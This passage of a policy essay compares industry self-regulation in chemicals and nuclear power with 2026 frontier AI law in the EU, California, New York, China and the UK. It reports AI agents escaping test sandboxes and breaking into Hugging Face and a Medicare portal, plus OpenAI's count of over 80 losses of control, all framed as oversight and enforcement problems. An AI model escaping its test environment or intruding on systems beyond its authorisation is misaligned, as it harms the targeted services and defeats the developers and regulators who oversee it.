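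*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), an earlier version of the accident study, suggests that auditors may have done little to prevent accidents because plants inside and outside the programme already had good reasons of their own to follow safety rules. It also found no significant benefit from membership itself between 1995 and 2010, which suggests that the programme prevented accidents mainly in its early years. Other companies may have caught up, partly because of binding rules. The federal workplace safety agency introduced a standard for dangerous chemical processes in 1992, and by 2002 the association itself recognised that regulation had caught up with its code.

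The certificates covered management practices, so an auditor could confirm that a company had a system for setting and reviewing targets even if the targets were low. AI safety frameworks have the same weakness when a developer decides for itself what counts as intolerable risk, or declines to define it. An outside auditor can then establish only that the developer followed its own procedure.

### Inspectors for nuclear plants

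In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, on the recommendation of a presidential panel, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's safety. Because electricity can come from other fuels, an accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this idea and describes the institute as a surprising success for self-regulation.

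INPO sends teams to examine a plant's equipment, procedures, staff knowledge and quality of management. Between 1980 and 2010 it carried out more than 1,200 such reviews, or about one every two years at each plant. It also trains staff and circulates the lessons of mishaps. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), drawing on Rees, describes a closed annual meeting where INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every company's grade, from one to five. Companies graded one received plaques. One executive, who called the practice "management by embarrassment", said that by the time the president reached the fours and fives, the chief executives of those companies were "feeling rather uneasy to say the least".

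INPO at first sent its evaluations to the whole industry. Rees noticed that the inspectors wrote them very tactfully, because the chief executives who controlled INPO worried that the reports might harm them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive, James Ellis, says that discussions became more candid. Secrecy made the inspectors more useful to the operators but left the public with no way to judge a plant from INPO's findings. A similar body for AI would face the same choice, and the public could accept confidential reports more easily if a government regulator also had access to the models.

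Reactor owners face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other large reactors must help pay.

### INPO or the regulator?

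Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor in the nuclear industry's improvement and suggest studying whether banks could have something similar. They note that some commentators give it an even larger role, arguing that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves much of its oversight to INPO and often adopts INPO's standards. American reactors went from producing less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them, and the American industry had no major accident in the three decades after Three Mile Island.

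It is difficult to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry. Major accidents are too rare for their absence to prove much. Taylor and Wolak list other causes of the improvement, including changes at the NRC after the accident. A few experienced companies bought many of the plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running.

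The best-known example of INPO's power is Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO found that the plant's managers were unwilling to enforce standards, found serious problems again a year later, and eventually wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive. When this failed, INPO formed a panel of industry figures, whose harsh report led the board to push the top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out the reforms, and safety improved.

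But the NRC had ordered Peach Bottom to close in March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty, and the plant was still idle when the managers left the following year. INPO diagnosed the problems and applied peer pressure, while the NRC's order kept the company from simply waiting for the criticism to pass. King and Lenox mention that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC closed one of the two plants. They also cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Even in the most admiring account, then, INPO relied on a regulator with the power to shut a plant, the sanction at the top of the enforcement pyramid.

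Officials drew the same conclusion after BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. William Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, said it might recommend that the oil industry copy INPO, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of the commission's final report, calls for more effective government oversight but describes a change in the industry's own safety culture as "most crucial".

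### Who keeps a promise to police itself?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had formally committed to regulating themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to keep their word.

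Close surveillance and explicit threats affect a company in different ways. Regular inspections of every plant make it likely that someone will notice a broken promise, and they assure a careful company that its rivals face the same scrutiny. A threat aimed at one company may lead it to promise whatever will satisfy the regulator. The result could also arise because regulators have more reason to threaten badly run companies. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's wish to behave well but cannot replace enforcement.

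Toffel and Short's earlier study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), gives an example of a useful promise to self-regulate. It examined an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that monitor themselves and report their own violations. Participants had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average, but the study found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records. Regulators sensibly inspected those facilities less often while continuing to watch the ones with bad records.

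Toffel and Short argue that a promise is evidence about a company only if a bad company would find it too hard to imitate. Reporting one's own violations passes this test, but any company can sign a code. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's disclosure of its test incidents in 2026 is stronger evidence than its signature on the White House commitments. This also suggests that governments should be careful about what they reward. If joining an AI safety accord earned a developer fewer inspections, as joining Responsible Care seems to have done for chemical companies, developers would have a reason to join even if they didn't intend to change anything.

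### How AI differs from chemicals and nuclear power

Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care because Congress had made emissions reports compulsory in 1986. The rule didn't limit those emissions, but it let outsiders test a voluntary promise. King and Lenox thought such a study would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is currently one of them. Emissions of a given chemical can be compared across plants by weight, but AI developers define unauthorised actions by agents differently, search different shares of their records and choose what to publish. A common definition would help if developers also had to report how many runs they had searched, because otherwise the company that searched most thoroughly would appear to be the most dangerous.

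Even then, some of the most serious dangers would be hard to measure. A chemical plant pollutes every year, so its owner can learn from the figures and outsiders can see a trend. A model that could help someone start an epidemic may show no sign of it in ordinary use. Nuclear operators have a similar problem with meltdowns, but they have studied for decades the smaller faults that precede one, such as unplanned shutdowns. AI developers are only beginning to learn which small failures are warnings of large ones.

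AI companies also compete more directly than nuclear operators did. In INPO's early years, most electricity companies had local monopolies and regulated prices. Detroit Edison could not win customers by running its reactor recklessly, and it gained none when a plant in Pennsylvania closed. A frontier AI developer can win customers by being reckless, and it may also gain them when a rival has a scandal, although the scandal may hurt it too if the public starts to distrust all AI. Developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. If each had to help pay for a catastrophe caused by any of the others, each would have a financial reason to want thorough inspections of the whole industry, including itself.

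Taylor and Wolak worry that competition will weaken nuclear safety too, now that many plants sell their power on open markets. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour, and the power usually sells for $50 to $60. In summer 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $40,000 an hour above its running costs when the price is $55, and nearly $3 million when it is $3,000. At that price, an owner who would normally shut down to investigate a fault might decide to wait. Reactor owners see such prices only briefly, but an AI developer ahead of its rivals has a comparable reason to hurry at every release.

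INPO has also had time to learn what a well-run plant looks like. In the period Taylor and Wolak studied, the last new American reactor was finished in 1996, so INPO's inspectors returned to the same machines for decades. Frontier developers replace their best models several times within the three years that a Responsible Care certificate lasts. Inspectors may still be able to check things that change more slowly, such as how a company isolates its tests and who can stop one, but last year's results are much weaker evidence about this year's model.

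AI is better placed in one respect, because peer pressure works best in a small group and there are far fewer frontier developers than the 101 utilities that had a stake in American reactors at the end of 1991. The developers' chief executives could meet in one room and see one another's grades. But INPO included every operator of an American nuclear plant, whereas an AI developer can stay away from such a meeting or work from a country whose government doesn't encourage it to attend. If the Clean Air Act results carry over, the developers with the worst records would be the least likely to keep any promise they made there.

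## What does the law now require, and is it enforced?

Premise 3 is that the law can catch designers' bad choices. Most laws on frontier AI require a developer to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it, rather than forbidding dangerous conduct as a speed limit does, so they are only as strict as the plan. They are also new. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Union could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until August 2026, and New York's law starts in January 2027.

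### Europe's duties for the most capable models

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025, anyone who brings a new general-purpose model to the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. Engineers usually estimate the number of operations by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens in its training text, and then by six. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^25,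 six times the threshold.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, but does not need a licence to train or release one.

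The Act does not specify how much risk may remain after a developer has reduced it. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while those that don't must show it some other way. Meta refused to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

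Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer defines levels of risk for each danger, decides in advance which levels are acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if its risks stay within those levels. The developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, has outside experts test the model. It must file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and on a disruption to critical infrastructure within two.

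The European rules are close to what companies promised in Seoul in 2024, but they add a regulator. The developer still decides first what counts as acceptable, but the AI Office can disagree and demand changes. How far this goes beyond holding a company to its own plan depends on whether the office can check what it receives. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter whose signatories, including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

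### The first requests for information

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that developers' duties applied for a year before anybody could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers that resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict models or remove them from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

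The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, probably on the 24th. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date, and Mätzler represents developers in their dealings with the office. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

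The Commission sent one set of requests to leading developers, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but The Next Web points out that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing to answer.

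On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's intrusions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

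A duty to report incidents has limited value if a developer doesn't look for them. OpenAI took 54 days to find its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal. No reporting deadline would have shortened that delay, but a duty to monitor might have, so the AI Office's questions about monitoring are at least as important as its questions about particular incidents.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing their replies. It had not fined anyone under these rules. Four months is a short time to expect a penalty, and the Commission has already used its requests to obtain answers that the companies had not volunteered.

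### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Any proceedings over the intrusions will have to address the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. Some legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the incident. But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico interprets the exemption as ending if the model gets out of the test and affects the European market.

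The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and an agent loose on the internet is operating in the real world, but OpenAI could reply that it never intended to test anything there. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce dangers that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That requirement would make little sense if everything before release were exempt, although it might refer only to the development of models that are later released.

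The exemption for work before release is also harder to claim if the model is already on sale. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes a test of two models, one of which OpenAI had not released.

Timing may cause another dispute. The intrusion took place between 10 and 13 July, when OpenAI already had duties under the Act but the Commission could not yet fine it for neglecting them. OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission could probably avoid this problem by basing a fine on failures that continued into August, or by ordering changes to future tests instead of imposing a fine. Such an order might protect people better than a fine, but only if the Act covers internal testing.

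If the companies are right, the law would not cover tests that developers run with the safeguards off, which would be a serious gap in the regulatory backstop.

### What the AI Omnibus postponed

Through amendments known as the AI Omnibus, the EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission. The delay does not affect the duties of frontier developers or the powers that began in August.

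The same package created one of the few outright bans on a kind of AI. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use a system in the EU that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for a frontier developer that fails to control systemic risk. The Act also bans some other practices, including certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring.

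No such ban covers a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon, partly because dangerous biological knowledge also has legitimate uses, whereas a regulator can recognise a "nudification" app by its purpose. The law therefore requires the developer to assess the risk, which leaves more room for argument than a ban would.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies more on developers' own plans and does not specify how safe a model has to be. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and how it protects its model weights. It must follow that framework, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It may not make false or misleading statements about these risks.

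New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same approach after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It gives developers less time to report incidents than that law does and sets higher fines for repeated violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
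|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
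| Outside checks | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The developer of the hypothetical model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would have extra duties in Europe but none under either state law. Illinois has enacted a third state law, SB 315. All three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute, which generally favours free markets, considers this the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

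*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach on similar grounds. Legislators may write ineffective rules that are hard to remove if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious danger if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. The report accepts that California still needs stronger ways of evaluating models and must make sure developers report enough about serious incidents.

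As passed in 2025, SB 53 mostly requires developers to report incidents in which somebody has died or been injured, for instance after a developer loses control of a model, or in which a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in under the exception, but it could have plausibly argued that it did not have to.

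OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By early October, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

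### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In its May framework, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

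OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and had rated Astra "critical" for hacking. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger most evident from the summer's incidents. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case a court would have to decide whether its framework also committed it to publishing them.

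The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The case matters more as a test of whether SB 53 can make a company's plan legally binding. Outsiders could spot the apparent lapse because OpenAI had named four categories and three tiers.

SB 53 lists subjects that every framework must cover, so the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, exaggerated a little when he told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." But a developer can cover a subject vaguely, and a law that punishes only broken promises gives the developer's lawyers a reason to do so. The state could reduce this problem by setting a minimum level of detail. It would also have to check frameworks when companies publish them, not only after something goes wrong.

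### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

California's main legal action over the intrusion relies on much older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. He had begun a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company.

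The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure conditions with constant monitoring, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

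OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on any of the allegations. The figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of cases of lost control, not of confirmed attacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

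Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI probably could not have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate through a service for installing software, but it could have predicted that models trained to break into computers might get out of a badly isolated sandbox. A court might consider that enough.

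The nuisance claim is more unusual. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI can answer that somebody has to find out how well these models hack, and European law requires the company to evaluate them. The state has a better argument about how OpenAI ran the test, because monitoring the agents would have kept most of the test's value and removed much of the danger.

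In its complaint, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. But a court may count violations differently. In a California case about pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its practices could be the most valuable result because it would apply to the next test.

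If the state wins on the first claim, companies' public statements about safety will carry more legal weight, whether or not those statements are part of a framework under SB 53. This would help enforce promises that now depend on reputation, but it might also lead companies to promise less.

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults. Florida's complaint, for example, relies on the state's law against unfair trade practices, according to its attorney general. Such general laws can cover dangers that no legislature has considered. But judges apply them case by case, usually after the harm has occurred, and developers can't be certain beforehand what they require.

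### Federal law and the attempts to block state rules

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, and has come closer to blocking state laws than to passing its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

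In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has, by his count, opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In September 2026 he and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI models itself.

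There is a reasonable case for a single national law, because each state could define an incident differently and a model released in one state is available in all of them. So far the conflict between state laws is modest, because New York copied much of California's approach. The danger for premise 3 is that Congress could remove the state laws without replacing them. At the end of September 2026 the largest AI companies gave the federal government a set of safety principles, but they are voluntary.

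Some general federal laws apply to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and in 2024 it said that existing law has no exemption for AI. On that view, a company whose AI agent deceives a customer can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. The FTC has since become more reluctant to punish companies for what other people might do with their tools. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose writing assistant could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC said that the order burdened innovation and that the original complaint had not shown a violation.

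That decision probably won't help a developer much when the agent is its own, because no customer comes between the company and what the agent does. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order and then show that the company violated it, a process better suited to repeated misconduct than to a single disaster.

Criminal law has a different gap. The main American statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would have had a straightforward case against a person who broke into Hugging Face as the agents did. A developer whose agents break in against instructions probably lacks the necessary intent, however careless it was, so nobody may be criminally liable.

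### China and the United Kingdom

China requires more of developers before release than the American states do. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. In practice, regulators test major chatbots before allowing them to launch. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

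A 2024 Chinese technical standard gives an idea of what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. This sets a legal minimum with a measurable pass mark, which neither the EU nor California has done for frontier models.

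But the standard mostly doesn't measure catastrophic risk. Its 31 risks include threats to the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass easily and still be good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. If a model broke into a computer system during an internal test, China's general cybersecurity laws would apply, just as they would if a person had done it. China forbids dangerous products, but its rules focus mainly on what chatbots tell the public.

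The United Kingdom has no dedicated AI statute. Its regulators apply general laws in their own fields, so the data protection authority handles AI that misuses personal information, and the medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices. These laws forbid particular harms, whatever technology causes them, but none requires frontier developers to publish or follow a safety plan.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which examined Mythos 5, is one of the world's most capable testing bodies, but it relies on companies to give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. It has no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer that ignores its findings. If a company stopped cooperating, the institute could test its models only after release, like any other customer.

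## Do voluntary promises lead to binding rules or delay them?

California requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework, a practice that AI companies began voluntarily. Britain still depends on those companies' goodwill to test their unreleased models. Voluntary promises can therefore lead to a law or take the place of one. The difference matters for premise 3 because the law can't catch a bad design choice if legislators have decided that companies' promises make a law unnecessary.

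### From company policy to law

The safety framework began in September 2023 as Anthropic's policy. Many of its competitors promised at the Seoul summit to publish similar frameworks. The EU wrote much the same idea into its Code of Practice, and California's legislature made it a legal duty in September 2025. New York and Illinois then passed their own laws.

Wildeford had described this path seven months before California's vote. A company tries out a practice, other companies adopt it and agree on it with governments, and it eventually becomes an industry norm. If some companies ignore it, or if it isn't enough, legislators can require it and add to it. He cites aviation as a precedent, where airlines adopted safety standards through their own associations and federal regulators later built on them.

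He values the trial stage because it is hard to write good rules in advance for a technology that few people understand. The US National Environmental Policy Act exists to protect the environment, but its reviews can take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects. A rule is less likely to backfire like this if several companies have already tried it.

Promises can also have some legal force before any legislature acts. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most frontier developers monitor their agents during hacking tests, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to persuade a judge that it took reasonable care, even if it never promised to monitor them.

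California's law resembles the companies' frameworks too closely to be a coincidence. But the companies' practice may have limited the law as well as inspired it. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later mostly requires what was already normal practice at the leading developers.

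Legislators also learn more from a trial about what companies can do than about whether it is enough. A framework may run for years without problems only because no model has reached its thresholds. The most useful result of this trial came five months after California's vote, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it did not want to be the only company to stop. That suggests a pause is the part of a framework that most needs to be legally binding.

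Wildeford himself doubts that this path is fast enough for AI. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and older industries could learn from their disasters. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law in response to the 1911 collapse of a dam at Austin, which killed 78 people. Learning from disaster may not be possible with AI, because a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody alive to pass a law.

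### How a promise can forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, offers a less flattering explanation of why companies regulate themselves. To get a law passed, its supporters have to spend time and money studying the problem, organising and lobbying. They will do so only if the law would improve on what companies already do by enough to justify the effort and expense. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by improving just enough that it is no longer worthwhile.

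Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 4 and be sure to succeed. If companies do nothing, the public gains 6 by campaigning. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up with 7 instead of 6, and the companies avoid the heavier burden of the law.

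In this example everybody gains, which is the best argument for letting companies pre-empt a law. But that result depends on the public being able to tell what the measures are worth. If they look worth 7 but are worth 2, the public gives up the campaign and ends up with 2 instead of 6. The public also loses if companies drop the measures once the campaign has ended. Both dangers are serious in AI, where outsiders can't see most of what developers do and several companies have already loosened their frameworks.

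The theory also implies that companies restrain themselves more when a law seems likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of legislation. Egorov and Harstad studied how such contests develop over time in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017). In their model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also causes delays.

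### Experiments on plastic packaging

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether modest voluntary programmes weaken the demand for law. They ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, groups that often press for environmental rules. In an example from Malhotra (2019), participants first said how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary programme and gave their opinion of the ban again.

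The researchers varied how much the companies promised and how many took part. In a "deep" programme, plastic containers would have 70% recycled content, and in a "shallow" one, 30%. A "broad" programme included every company in the industry, and a "narrow" one included half.

Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. In the researchers' simulations, supporters of regulation won 68% of the time when companies did nothing. That fell to 16% when all companies adopted the shallow standard and 4% when all adopted the deep one. With every company taking part, the shallow standard therefore gave companies about four fifths of the political benefit of the deep one. These percentages are chances of winning, so a fairly small shift in opinion could change them a lot.

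Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work. He suggests that participation matters to people because a programme covering the whole industry looks like a true substitute for a law. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer reached a similar conclusion about Swiss companies' conduct abroad in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021).

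### Does this carry over to AI?

Most people understand the difference between 30% and 70% recycled content, but far fewer can tell a thorough audit of an AI model from a superficial one. With AI, the public may therefore rely even more on how many companies have signed a voluntary pledge.

A survey experiment on AI gives some further reason to expect this. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, left the rules to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. Putting safety first made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, while government control added only about three. On average, participants rated even self-regulation above the midpoint of the scale. A voluntary scheme that seemed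 to put safety first might therefore satisfy many of them.

But preferences between government and company control varied by country. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The survey took place in December 2025, before the summer's intrusions, and did not test how people react when companies make promises.

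The packaging experiments also left out what happens after a promise. Participants heard about a programme and answered straight away, whereas in politics opponents reply, journalists investigate and some promises fail in public. An incident like the intrusion into Hugging Face makes it much easier to campaign for a law, because people no longer need to be told there is a problem. A few weeks after that intrusion, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. So voluntary AI promises can probably weaken demand for a law, but the effect may last only until the next serious failure.

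### The White House accord

The largest current test began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. When reporters asked Trump whether the accord was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding," according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The accord contains no penalties, and no agency is responsible for supervising it.

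The accord allows for later legislation. ANI, an Indian news agency, quotes its line that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The steps are four layers of controls and audits. The signatories agreed on dates for them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
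|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangers such as hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Who decides whether the controls are good enough |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
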